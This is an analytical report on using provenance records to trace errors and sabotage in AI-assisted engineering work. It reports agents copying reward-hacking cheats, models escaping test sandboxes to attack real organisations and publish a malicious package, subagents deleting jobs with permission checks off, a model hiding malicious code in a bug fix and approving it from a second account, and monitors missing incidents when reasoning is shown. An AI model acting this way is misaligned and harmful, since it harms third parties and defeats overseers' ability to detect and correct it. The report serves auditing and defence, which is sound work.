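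Leith's tool splits the program into small blocks and retrieves each block's history from Git. That history is cut off when somebody moves part of a file into a new one, so the tool then searches the old file for the block's text and, if that text isn't unique, for the name of the function around it. If two functions share a name, the tool reports the block as unresolved. Adding the search by function name cut the unresolved share from 11.4 to 0.4 per cent, though the paper elsewhere gives the remainder as 1.9 per cent. Both figures are low, but they measure how often the tool fails to give an answer, not how often its answers are wrong, so they can't be compared with the scores for SZZ.

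The transcripts also contained errors that Git never recorded. Leith looked for tests that failed and then passed after an edit in the same session, and excluded cases where the model had broken the code on purpose to check a test. The model generated code on 105 occasions, and on 15 of them (14.3 per cent) it made a real error and fixed it before committing. Eight errors were in the tests, four were in the program, and in three cases the model had not updated the tests after a correct change.

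A forward search may still need to cover errors fixed before the commit, because the agent could have copied a wrong result into a to-do list or a note for the next session before the fix. Leith reports no such case, but if one occurred, only the transcript would show where the copied result came from. Claude Code deleted some of the project's transcripts after 30 days, its default, before Leith noticed the setting.

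A firm might ask an agent to find the cause of a fault. In the same project, about one in ten of the model's statements about the cause of a problem was wrong. When the user couldn't open a file, for example, the model's explanation was that the file was in a separate part of the system. The file had never existed, because every attempt to create it had failed. An agent can save an investigator a lot of searching, but someone still has to check its diagnosis against the record.

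Defects often stay in code longer than the 30 days a transcript is kept. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,600 commits that named one of five AI assistants, from 6,299 public repositories. They ran automatic code checkers on the files before and after each commit, then checked whether each new issue remained in the latest version of the project.

| Age of the issue | Issues tracked | Still present |
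|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
| All | 464,900 | 22.7% |

The share of issues still present doesn't fall steadily with age. Among issues more than three months old, 53,692 were still present, long after the default retention period had expired. In one project, the agent Devin introduced an undefined variable that would crash the program whenever that code ran, and the error took 42 days to fix.

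Most of the issues the checkers found were less serious than that one, and 89.3 per cent were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. In a hand-checked sample, 85.9 per cent of the reported issues were real and the survival label was right 84.8 per cent of the time. The study didn't compare AI code with human code, so the figures don't show that AI defects last longer. Liu and colleagues also looked only for the original issue, not its effects on other artifacts. Their study is a reason to keep provenance records for longer than a month, but it doesn't test whether the records work.

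### When the suspect set is too wide

The bracket's table lists only what each artifact was made from. If the firm instead counts every file in a session's context as an input, an error in any of those files makes everything written afterwards in that session suspect.

Security investigators have the same difficulty when they trace an intrusion through the programs and files on a computer. *HADES* (2024) describes a cautious rule under which each input to a long-running program counts as a cause of every later output, and the field calls the result dependency explosion. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports that the graphs can have more than a million links, and cites a survey in which managers thought 10 to 100 was about right for their analysts.

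A hypothetical example shows how quickly the number of possibly affected artifacts could grow in a design project. Suppose each affected artifact is in the context of three later sessions, and each session writes five new artifacts. One error could then affect up to 15 artifacts in the first step, 225 in the second and 3,375 in the third. If only one in five of the new artifacts at each step depends on an affected one, the error actually affects 3, 9 and 27.

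*Provenance as Dependency Analysis*, a 2007 paper, treats part of an output as dependent on part of an input if changing the input may change the output. An engineer can test this with `bracket.py` by raising the load to 5.4 kN and rerunning the script. If the script calculates the wall thickness from the load, the wall gets thicker. But if the model worked out the thickness during the session and wrote only `wall = 5.0` in the script, the shape stays the same even though the 5 mm depends on the load. The engineer can then test the dependence only by rerunning the model with the new load.

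Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, treat dependence as something that always has to be inferred, because a log shows what an agent used but not whether it affected the output. The agent's own citations are the weakest evidence of dependence, since a model may cite a passage that had no effect on its answer. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found no benchmark that tests the whole chain of provenance.

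Inferring a dependence can involve repeated testing, as an experiment in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) shows. Two models wrote a short function under twelve standing rules. One rule said to preserve the type of number the user supplied, so an input of 3.5 should have given 29.75. Both models wrote code that did this when given only that rule, but their code rejected 3.5 when they were given all twelve. Mitsui removed the other rules one at a time, and only removing the rule about invalid input restored the right answer. The models had apparently treated a decimal as invalid.

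For another function, three runs per condition suggested that either of two rules was responsible for the error. With nine runs per condition, removing the invalid-input rule restored the right answer every time, while removing the other rule did so only four times. Testing each of twelve rules nine times would take 108 runs to explain one short function, and this is possible only while the model is still available.

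A firm can't do this for every file an agent has opened. It can limit the problem by starting a new session for each requirement, so that fewer unrelated files share a context. It can also keep finer records, which *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey of the security work, concludes are the fundamental remedy, while later filtering only reduces the problem. For R-12, that means a link to the sentence in the load document as well as to the file. After an error, the firm can recheck the recorded derivations first, then the files that were merely in context.

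### When it is too narrow

Missing links are more dangerous than extra ones, because nobody knows to look. Suppose an engineer reads 4.5 kN on the screen and types it into a spreadsheet to choose the bolts. The spreadsheet has no link to R-12, so the forward search misses it and the bolts stay too weak.

The firm can search for the number itself, but it has to think of the forms the number might take. The load could appear as 4,500 N, as about 459 kilograms-force or 1,012 pounds-force, or only as 6.75 kN after someone has applied the safety factor. A search for "4.5" would also return unrelated dimensions, such as the diameter of every 4.5 mm hole.

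Software can miss links as well. In tests of ten scenarios, NovaFabric recorded every expected model call but only about 65 per cent of the evidence each scenario should have produced, because it doesn't yet capture some types of event. A fast search over such a graph may still return an incomplete answer.

*SIRCA* (2026), a method for finding the cause of an agent's failure, fills gaps with likely links based on the files that steps share and a language model's judgement. A step with no valid path to the failure stays on the list as a weak candidate, so a missing link alone can't exclude it. NovaFabric labels each link as observed or inferred. A firm that adds inferred links should do the same, or an auditor may mistake them for observed ones.

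### Agents that imitate what they read

A bad idea can also spread without anyone copying text. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions required agents to report a faulty test and forbade tricks to pass it, such as recognising its input and returning the expected answer. Vaid counted those tricks as cheating.

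Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

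In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code, so a tool that looks for copied lines would have found no connection between the cheats. A log of which sessions had opened the shared file would have helped, but it would also have produced more suspects. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. If the firm rechecked every agent with a cheating neighbour, a little under half of the checks would find cheating.

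The effect also carried over to new work. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty team file, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, close to that baseline. A suspect set should therefore include later work from the same conversation, even if it concerns a different part.

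Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the file cheated too. Investigators need rejected CAD revisions kept, but it would be prudent to store them where working agents can't read them. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared file stops the spread.

The experiments show that one session can influence another in a way that derivation links between artifacts would miss, but they did not test provenance records. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may not apply to design work.

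### A checker with the same mistake

Several sessions can also make the same mistake without any contact. If a model tends to read an ambiguous requirement one way, twenty separate sessions may all read it that way. The derivation graph links these sessions only by the model's name.

A checker built on that model may repeat the error because it learned from the same data and is likely to accept the author's reading. It may also work from the same defective input. If the model misreads a blurred 5.4 in the customer's scan as 4.5, a second session that compares R-12 with the scan could make the same mistake and confirm the wrong figure.

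Mitsui cites a study by Richter and Papadakis, which found that a model asked repeatedly to implement an ambiguous requirement tends to settle on one interpretation. In a second study Mitsui cites, two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28 per cent of inputs, while two from different models did so on 57 per cent. A checker from another provider should therefore catch more of these errors, though different models also share many mistakes.

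Vaid's reviewer was the same model as the agents it reviewed, yet it caught 171 of 172 cheats, probably because the cheats broke a written rule that it could compare with the code. A reviewer has no such rule to check against when an assumption is unstated.

Mitsui measured how often tests miss such assumptions. The benchmark has 40 small programming tasks. Each task's requirement leaves one question open, and two reference programs implement different answers to it. Three models each wrote five sets of tests per task, 600 sets in all. In 42.7 per cent of the sets, no test could distinguish the two programs. Model reviewers did worse. They read the requirement, code and tests to look for departures from what the user wanted, but named the open question in only 4 of 30 reviews. Mitsui did not compare checkers that use the same model as the code's author with checkers that use other models,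 so these results don't show how much sharing a model adds to the problem.

### Recording the choices a specification left open

Mitsui proposes recording each such choice before anyone writes the final code. A model lists the questions that the requirement leaves open. For each question, it writes two throwaway programs that answer it differently and finds an input on which their results differ. A person then chooses the right result. Mitsui calls the question, the input and the chosen result together a decision pin.

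For the bracket's control code, R-12 doesn't settle whether a load exactly at the limit counts as an overload. One program raises the alarm at 4.5 kN and the other only above it. An input of 4.5 separates them, while 3 or 6 would not. If the engineer chooses "no alarm", the pin is:

| Part of the pin | Entry |
|---|---|
| Open question | Does a load exactly at the limit count as an overload? |
| Input | 4.5 kN |
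| Chosen result | No alarm |

On the benchmark, one model produced a usable pin for the intended question in 34 of the 40 tasks and another in 36. Mitsui then used the pins to check 703 programs that the models had written without seeing the pins. The pins' results matched the benchmark's classification in 96 to 97 per cent of cases, and some of the mismatches came from errors in the benchmark. Models given a pin as an instruction followed it at the recorded input in all 210 attempts. A written rule that stated its scope clearly worked just as well, so a pin's advantage is that the firm can also run it as a test.

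Mitsui's study comes closer to testing provenance than Vaid's experiments do, because it measures whether a particular kind of record is accurate and usable. But each task is a single function with one open question, and Mitsui did not measure how long people need to make the choices or whether pins help anyone trace an error later.

They plausibly would, since a pin gives a shared assumption its own place in the derivation graph. If the customer later says that a load at the limit should raise the alarm, the firm can search forward from the pin to everything written under that assumption. The pin would not have revealed the swapped digits, because R-12 states the load and leaves no question open about it. The pin also needs a link to R-12, because once the firm corrects the limit to 5.4 kN, a load of 4.5 kN raises no alarm under either reading, and the pin will pass whichever reading the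 code follows.

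## What happens when an organisation searches its records for past incidents?

A forward search starts from a known error, but an organisation can also search its records for problems that nobody has reported. Anthropic did this on a very large scale in 2026, and its searches show what can go wrong when an organisation audits itself from stored transcripts. Because Anthropic searched logs of AI evaluations and training runs rather than design files, the results don't show how easily a firm would find a wrong load in a CAD project.

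### Four incidents and three searches

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and had identified three incidents by the next day. An evaluation run is a single session in which a model works on a task in a controlled environment while its actions are logged for review (Fortune, 2026).

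The tasks were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it had no internet access. In fact, a mistake in the set-up of tests built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had left the connection open, and the models attacked real organisations. Two further searches followed:

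| Search | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 evaluation runs | Three incidents, the earliest from April |
| August | A set of runs that the July search had missed | One incident, from January |
| By 9 September | About 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of them flagged for closer review | The same four incidents, and no others of similar or worse severity |

Anthropic found the missed set while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was going to investigate the incidents. The last search was much broader and included training environments, the logs of subagents (agents started by another agent) and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity.

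### Months without a reader

Anthropic had a transcript of the January incident for about seven months before anyone noticed what it contained. Once someone looked, finding the first three incidents took a day, so the delay had little to do with the difficulty of the search. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but otherwise generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

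Samples are good for measuring common problems and poor for finding rare ones. The four incidents involved seven runs in total. If Anthropic had read a random 1 per cent of all its runs, the chance of including at least one of the seven would have been

1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.07

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* suggests that unread records are a common problem. METR lists cases in which agents knowingly went beyond their task, and no agent effectively erased the evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. However, the list includes only known incidents, and an agent that erased its traces would be less likely to appear on it.

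Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, criticised Anthropic for searching its records only after a rival's disclosure. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in the company's earlier reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The blogger thezvi (2026) made much the same objection in *Anthropic Risk Report*, but misread the 141,006 runs as cases in which a model definitely had internet access, rather than cases in which it could have had access.

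Anthropic had said openly in July that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, but it called the review proactive because none of the affected organisations had detected the activity. That is fair, since no victim had complained, but it doesn't answer the criticism, which was about the three months before 23 July. Anthropic also told Casar that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could test that claim without the logs.

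Casar also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later, the company disclosed the fourth. It has since published the transcript of the most serious incident. It has also given METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff, who may share confidential information. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers could use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. Outsiders with this kind of access can look for records that the company overlooked, which they could not do if it only published a few selected transcripts.

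### The runs missing from the list

The July search covered the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. To work quickly, the company used AI agents to search, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The January incident was not among the 141,006 transcripts, so reading them more carefully would not have uncovered it.

An organisation can guard against missing records by comparing its list with a count from another source. If the bracket's designers are billed for 5,000 model sessions but their archive holds 4,900, they know that 100 are missing without reading any records. Anthropic got its second count by accident, when it had to prepare the material for METR.

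Some of the relevant records may also belong to another organisation. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs a model took action against real targets on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of these actions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic had not yet reviewed those transcripts when it published its risk report in mid-August. Other evaluators have had to search their own records. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

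### What it costs to read everything

No team of people could read 481 million transcripts, and having a capable model read them all would be expensive, so Anthropic searched in two stages. It first flagged transcripts with simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million, or 1.9 per cent. Claude then read only the flagged transcripts.

At a hypothetical price of one cent per transcript, having a model read all 481 million would cost $4.81 million. Reading only the flagged ones would cost $92,000, plus the cost of running the filter. The saving depends almost entirely on how many transcripts the filter can discard.

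Whatever the filter discards, nobody reads, so a mistake at the first stage is permanent. It is reassuring that the search found all four known incidents again, but four is a small number. By the same calculation as for the ten successful runs of the DUCTILE agent, four successes out of four support a detection rate of only

0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

or 47 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Even that assumes the known incidents are typical of the unknown ones, and they may be easier to find, since earlier searches had already found them.

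The result also covers only incidents "of similar or worse severity", so there could be milder ones among the 9.2 million. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. It adds that legal duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows about one. A company that doesn't read its records therefore has less to report, which gives it a reason not to search them.

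The bracket's designers would have a much smaller job. Twenty engineers who each ran ten sessions a day for 250 working days would produce 50,000 transcripts a year, about a third as many as in the July search. They would need a different filter, because a swapped digit leaves no web address to search for. A program could compare every number in a requirement with the numbers in the documents that the session had opened, and flag any that did not match. It would flag R-12, as long as 4.5 did not appear elsewhere in the load document. It would also flag every correct unit conversion, which a model or an engineer would have to rule out at the second stage.

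### A setting that switched off the log

Anthropic's risk report of 14 August describes another kind of gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate and test the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the filters would have flagged. Anyone who searched that log during those eleven months would have found no flags from contractors and could have mistaken this for good behaviour.

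Anthropic still had raw transcripts, so it could run the missing check late. Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed every message people sent in the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmful purposes as well as legitimate ones.

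This conclusion depends heavily on how well Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous content, because spot checks could miss a large number of dangerous exchanges. If staff read 300 unflagged exchanges at random and found nothing wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 1.3 million exchanges, at 95 per cent confidence. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also says the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

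A firm should store raw transcripts through a service that keeps working when somebody turns a filter off. It should also test the filter from time to time with a known bad example, such as a requirement with a deliberately wrong number, and confirm that a flag appears in the log.

In another case in the risk report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. ai.rud.is reports that the company noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no transcript or other record that could confirm this.

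### Taking the model's word for it

A transcript may include the model's visible reasoning, which is the text it generates while working out its next action. In the most serious of the four incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet around it as a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and considered the models' mistaken belief arguably reasonable.

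Anthropic withdrew that reading in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. By then, researchers had tested the explanation by showing fresh sessions of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident on its own. These sessions judged 79 per cent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

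The researchers also restarted the model from points in the saved transcript after editing the evidence it could see. When they restarted it just before it committed to the PyPI plan, signs that the internet was real raised the share of continuations that acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share that acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, and even then 22 per cent of the continuations looked for a simulated way to upload it.

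These results are good evidence that the stated belief alone does not explain the behaviour. They don't establish that the model was lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was aware of being misleading. The company describes the problem as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to favour carrying on. Anthropic used other models to grade most of the outputs and could not check every grade by hand, so it trusts the comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

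Most firms could repeat only part of this work. They can restart a hosted model from an edited transcript until the provider retires it. Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal state, which these firms can't do.

Biased reasoning can mislead an automated reader too. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions. With the reasoning removed, so that the monitor saw only the messages from the user, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent. The difference matters even more if a monitor reads only a sample. ai.rud.is reports that the incidents behind the August report's higher risk rating all fell in a category of traffic that was sampled at 0.2 per cent. Suppose a monitor reads that share of individual actions at random and flags each one independently. Over the run's 1,880 or so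 actions, its chance of raising at least one flag would be

with the reasoning: 1 − (1 − 0.002 × 0.01)¹⁸⁸⁰ ≈ 0.04

without it: 1 − (1 − 0.002 × 0.5)¹⁸⁸⁰ ≈ 0.85

Removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss an incident. In another of the incidents, an internal research model eventually wrote in its reasoning that its target was real, then stopped. The monitor flagged that run only because of that reasoning, and flagged none of the tool calls or results. An auditor should therefore have each transcript read twice, first without the reasoning and then with it.

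### When there is less reasoning to save

Visible reasoning would become weaker evidence if models came to solve more hard problems without writing down their steps. It is already incomplete, since models do not always state everything that goes into an answer, as Anthropic acknowledges. Even so, the company's researchers trust visible reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions more than their other methods, because they have the most experience interpreting these two.

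Training can also make the reasoning less reliable. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, because doing this could teach the model to hide how it actually reaches its answers. In its August account, the company disclosed that several configuration errors had caused it to do this by accident in a fraction of its training runs.

Customers often see less of a model's reasoning and output than the developer does. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has supplied summaries of its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4, to make the models harder to copy. For Claude Fable 5, a smaller model also shortens and rewords much of the text that appears between tool calls. A firm that saves every word it receives may therefore be keeping a paraphrase, and should label it as one in the provenance record.

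The transcript of the session that produced R-12 would be useful even if it contained no reasoning. It would show that the model opened a document containing 5.4 kN and then wrote 4.5, which is enough to correct the requirement and start a forward search. But an investigator might never learn why the model swapped the digits, and so could not tell whether it was likely to do it again.

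## Do the records help to detect deliberate, subtle sabotage?

An investigator who can't tell why a model swapped two digits can't rule out that the swap was deliberate. Suppose a person or the model wrote 4.5 kN into requirement R-12 on purpose. Sabotage here means a defect that a person or an AI system plants and disguises as ordinary work. This one would be hard to recognize as sabotage because the figure is plausible, the bracket holds in normal service, and anyone who finds the error will probably take it for a typing mistake.

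An auditor concerned about sabotage has three tasks: noticing a defect, identifying who or what planted it, and finding other defects from the same source. Provenance records help much more with some of these tasks than with others.

### Noticing the defect

The provenance record for a sabotaged R-12 would match the honest one entry for entry, with the same load document, summary, model and approval, all with valid hashes and signatures. The saboteur wouldn't have to forge anything, because a true account of how R-12 was made would contain nothing suspicious. Forward and backward searches don't help at this stage either, since both start from a known fault.

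As with an honest mistake, only a comparison with the customer's load document reveals the wrong number. A more careful saboteur could leave every number unchanged and omit a sentence about shock loads from the summary. A program that compares figures would find no mismatch, so a reviewer would have to notice the omission.

Few firms can check everything this closely, so suppose the bracket's designers check a sample. Their project has 2,000 AI contributions, and four of them contain planted defects. Reviewers read 200 contributions at random, and when they read a defective one, they spot the defect half the time. The chance of finding any particular defect is

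(200 ÷ 2,000) × 0.5 = 0.05

and the chance of finding at least one of the four is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁴ ≈ 0.185

More than 80 per cent of such audits would find nothing. Reviewers who never missed a defect would raise the chance of finding one to only 34 per cent, because most of the defects would still be outside the sample. With the original reviewers, the firm would need to read about 1,750 of the 2,000 contributions for a 90 per cent chance of finding a defect.

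Records can help by showing reviewers where to look. Someone who wants the bracket to break has little reason to tamper with the paint specification. Suppose traceability links show that 300 contributions affect load-bearing parts, and all four defects are among them. If the reviewers spend their 200 readings there, they find each defect with probability one-third, and the chance of finding at least one is

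1 − (2 ÷ 3)⁴ ≈ 0.80

This large gain comes from the links between requirements and parts, which engineers recorded long before AI. Knowing which model wrote each contribution adds nothing to it.

### Slip or sabotage?

If the reviewers do find R-12, a backward search can show where 5.4 became 4.5. If the model's raw output has 5.4 and the approved requirement has 4.5, the reviewers can ask the engineer who edited the text to explain the change. If the output already has 4.5, the cause could be the model, the prompt template or a hidden instruction in a file that the model read, so the suspects include anyone who could edit the template or the file. If nobody has forged the record, it narrows down who had the opportunity, but it doesn't reveal a motive.

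A single pair of swapped digits says almost nothing about intent, whereas a pattern might. If honest swaps are equally likely to raise or lower a load, the chance that four of them all make a part weaker is

0.5⁴ = 1/16

That is suggestive at most. If honest errors were equally likely to go either way, ten out of ten would happen by chance once in 1,024 times. Even this figure may exaggerate the evidence, because colleagues may notice an oddly heavy bracket sooner than a slightly weak one, so the honest errors that survive may lean towards weakness. While the model is still available, the firm could also rerun the drafting prompt with different loads and see whether the model lowers them only where a failure could hurt someone.

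The same difficulty arose in November 2026, when several developers accused Claude of deliberately damaging their machine-learning projects, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). One of them, who posts as Astropulse, compared an image model built with Claude and trained for 24,000 steps with one built with Google's Gemini Neon and trained for only 4,000. Astropulse then had Gemini Neon audit other projects, and reported that removing Claude's changes made the software run 1.6 times faster. Anthropic replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work".

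Knowing that Claude wrote the code doesn't settle whether it was sabotaged, because careless code can be slow too. The auditor was also a competitor's model, working for someone who already suspected Claude. A fairer test would have both models build the same project several times and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Anthropic's denial is narrower than it may seem, since models also do things nobody trained them to do.

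Anthropic admitted to secretly limiting some AI research on Claude Fable 5 for two days in June, which it called a mistake. A customer's provenance record from those days would have the correct model name but no sign of the limits.

### Finding the other three

Once the reviewers have found one defect, the records become far more useful. Suppose R-12 came from version 7 of the drafting prompt. The firm searches for that version's content hash and gets 40 other contributions, which happen to include the three remaining defects. If the reviewers read all 40 and still spot only half of what they see, the chance of finding at least one more is

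1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

If they had picked 40 of the other 1,999 contributions at random, the chance would have been about 3 per cent. They are therefore almost thirty times as likely to find something with the same amount of reading.

The reviewers are less likely to find all three defects. They would do so only one time in eight, and on average would find one and a half. They could do better because they now know what to look for. A program that compared every number with its source would find any other swapped loads among the 40, but not a missing sentence about shock loads.

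All of this depends on finding a first defect, which the random audit does less than one time in five. It also depends on the defects sharing something that the firm recorded. A saboteur who knows about the records can spread the defects over unrelated sessions, templates and accounts, so that the search from R-12 finds none of the others.

The search also fails if the defects share only a model that writes nearly everything. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. If one model had written 1,600 of the bracket project's 2,000 contributions, searching for its name would rule out only 400. More detailed entries, such as the template, the session and the files the model read, could still narrow the search if the fault lay in one of them. But if the model plants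 defects wherever it gets the chance, all 1,600 contributions are suspect and no record can narrow the search further.

### Three precedents from before AI agents

People planted hidden defects in software and designs long before AI agents could, and three well-known cases help show how useful a record of origin is.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the first in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns source code into a program that a machine can run. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled Unix's login program. A second alteration made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete them from the compiler's source code, and every later compiler built with the altered one would still have them.

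Thompson's audience learned about the trick because he told them. A complete provenance record would not have helped them detect it. The record would have accurately shown that the login program was built from clean source code with the usual compiler, which was also built from clean source code.

David A. Wheeler later developed a test for it. An investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If compilation is repeatable, a difference means that the suspect compiler doesn't match its source. As with R-12, comparison with something the saboteur did not control reveals the defect. The record identifies the exact source code and settings to use.

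The second case, known as "dr0wned", was a 2016 experiment by Sofia Belikovetsky and colleagues. They broke into a computer that held the design file for a drone's 3D-printed propeller, added small internal cavities to the design and put the file back. The printed propeller looked normal but broke in flight, and the drone crashed.

A provenance record could have exposed this sabotage before anyone printed the part. The researchers changed the file after it was finished, so comparing its content hash with the original's would have revealed the change. If the cavities had been in the design when an engineer approved it, the hashes would have matched.

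A firm that prints its brackets also needs a signed record of each file conversion. Software converts the CAD model into a print file, usually a mesh of triangles, and then into instructions for the printer. Each conversion produces a new file with a new hash, so without these records the firm can't tell an ordinary conversion from a tampered one. Weighing the finished part can't replace them, because a cavity 3 mm across in each direction would remove only about 0.07 grams from an aluminium bracket, and less if loose metal powder stayed inside.

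Researchers have therefore also tried to check the printing itself. In 2017 Christian Bayens and colleagues looked for altered interiors by recording the printer's sound, tracking its print head and examining the printed material. Such checks compare each print with a trusted reference, so they will miss sabotage in the design if the firm made the reference from that same design.

The third case was real sabotage. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. Two releases in early 2024 then contained a backdoor that could let the holder of a secret key run commands on some servers through SSH, the usual remote login service.

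Most of the malicious code was in Git, disguised as test data. The code that activated it was only in the project's release archives. The Git history accurately showed that Jia Tan had added some test files. Comparing the archives with Git would have revealed the extra code, but release archives usually contain generated files that aren't in Git, so a difference was not unusual.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed the xz backdoor after noticing that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. The Git history became useful only then, when developers went through Jia Tan's other work. They found, among other things, a stray full stop in a build file that had quietly disabled one of xz's security features. They also reversed an older change Jia Tan had made to another project. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name, but developers could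 still find the other changes because the saboteur had kept using it.

The AI agent Claude Mythos 5 attempted something similar in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026. It went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious attack, as ai.rud.is describes it, the agent targeted the wrong open-source project, registered accounts through the anonymity network Tor and proposed a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside. It then used a second account to approve its own change.

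The project's own history would have shown a contributor, a reviewer and a real bug fix. A rule that counts approvals only from known people would have excluded the fake reviewer, but it would not have stopped Jia Tan, who had earned the other maintainers' trust.

### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Much of the evidence on sabotage by AI systems comes from experiments. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, for example, ran simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code. These results show that models sometimes do this in a staged setting, but not how often it happens in ordinary work. Anthropic also publishes assessments of how likely its models are to cause serious harm, arguing from tests, logs and knowledge of its own safeguards.

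Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 covers only model actions that raise the risk of a later catastrophe, so a weak bracket would not count. It rates that risk as "very low but not negligible". One of its eight scenarios is a code backdoor that a future, more dangerous model could find and use.

The company relies partly on records of code changes to catch backdoors. People review changes before they enter shared codebases, and a Claude model checks proposed changes for errors, security holes and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects. The mismatch check comes closest to comparing R-12 with its source, but it depends on the stated purpose being correct. For the bracket, that purpose would be to implement a load limit of 4.5 kN.

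Another Claude model reads sessions of Claude Code after they happen:

| Stage | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| Coverage | At least 10% of code edits and commands, for over 90% of employees |
| Flags raised | About 10,000 a week |
| Filtering | A second model removes common false alarms |
| Human reading | Summaries of the rest, and about 20 transcripts a week |

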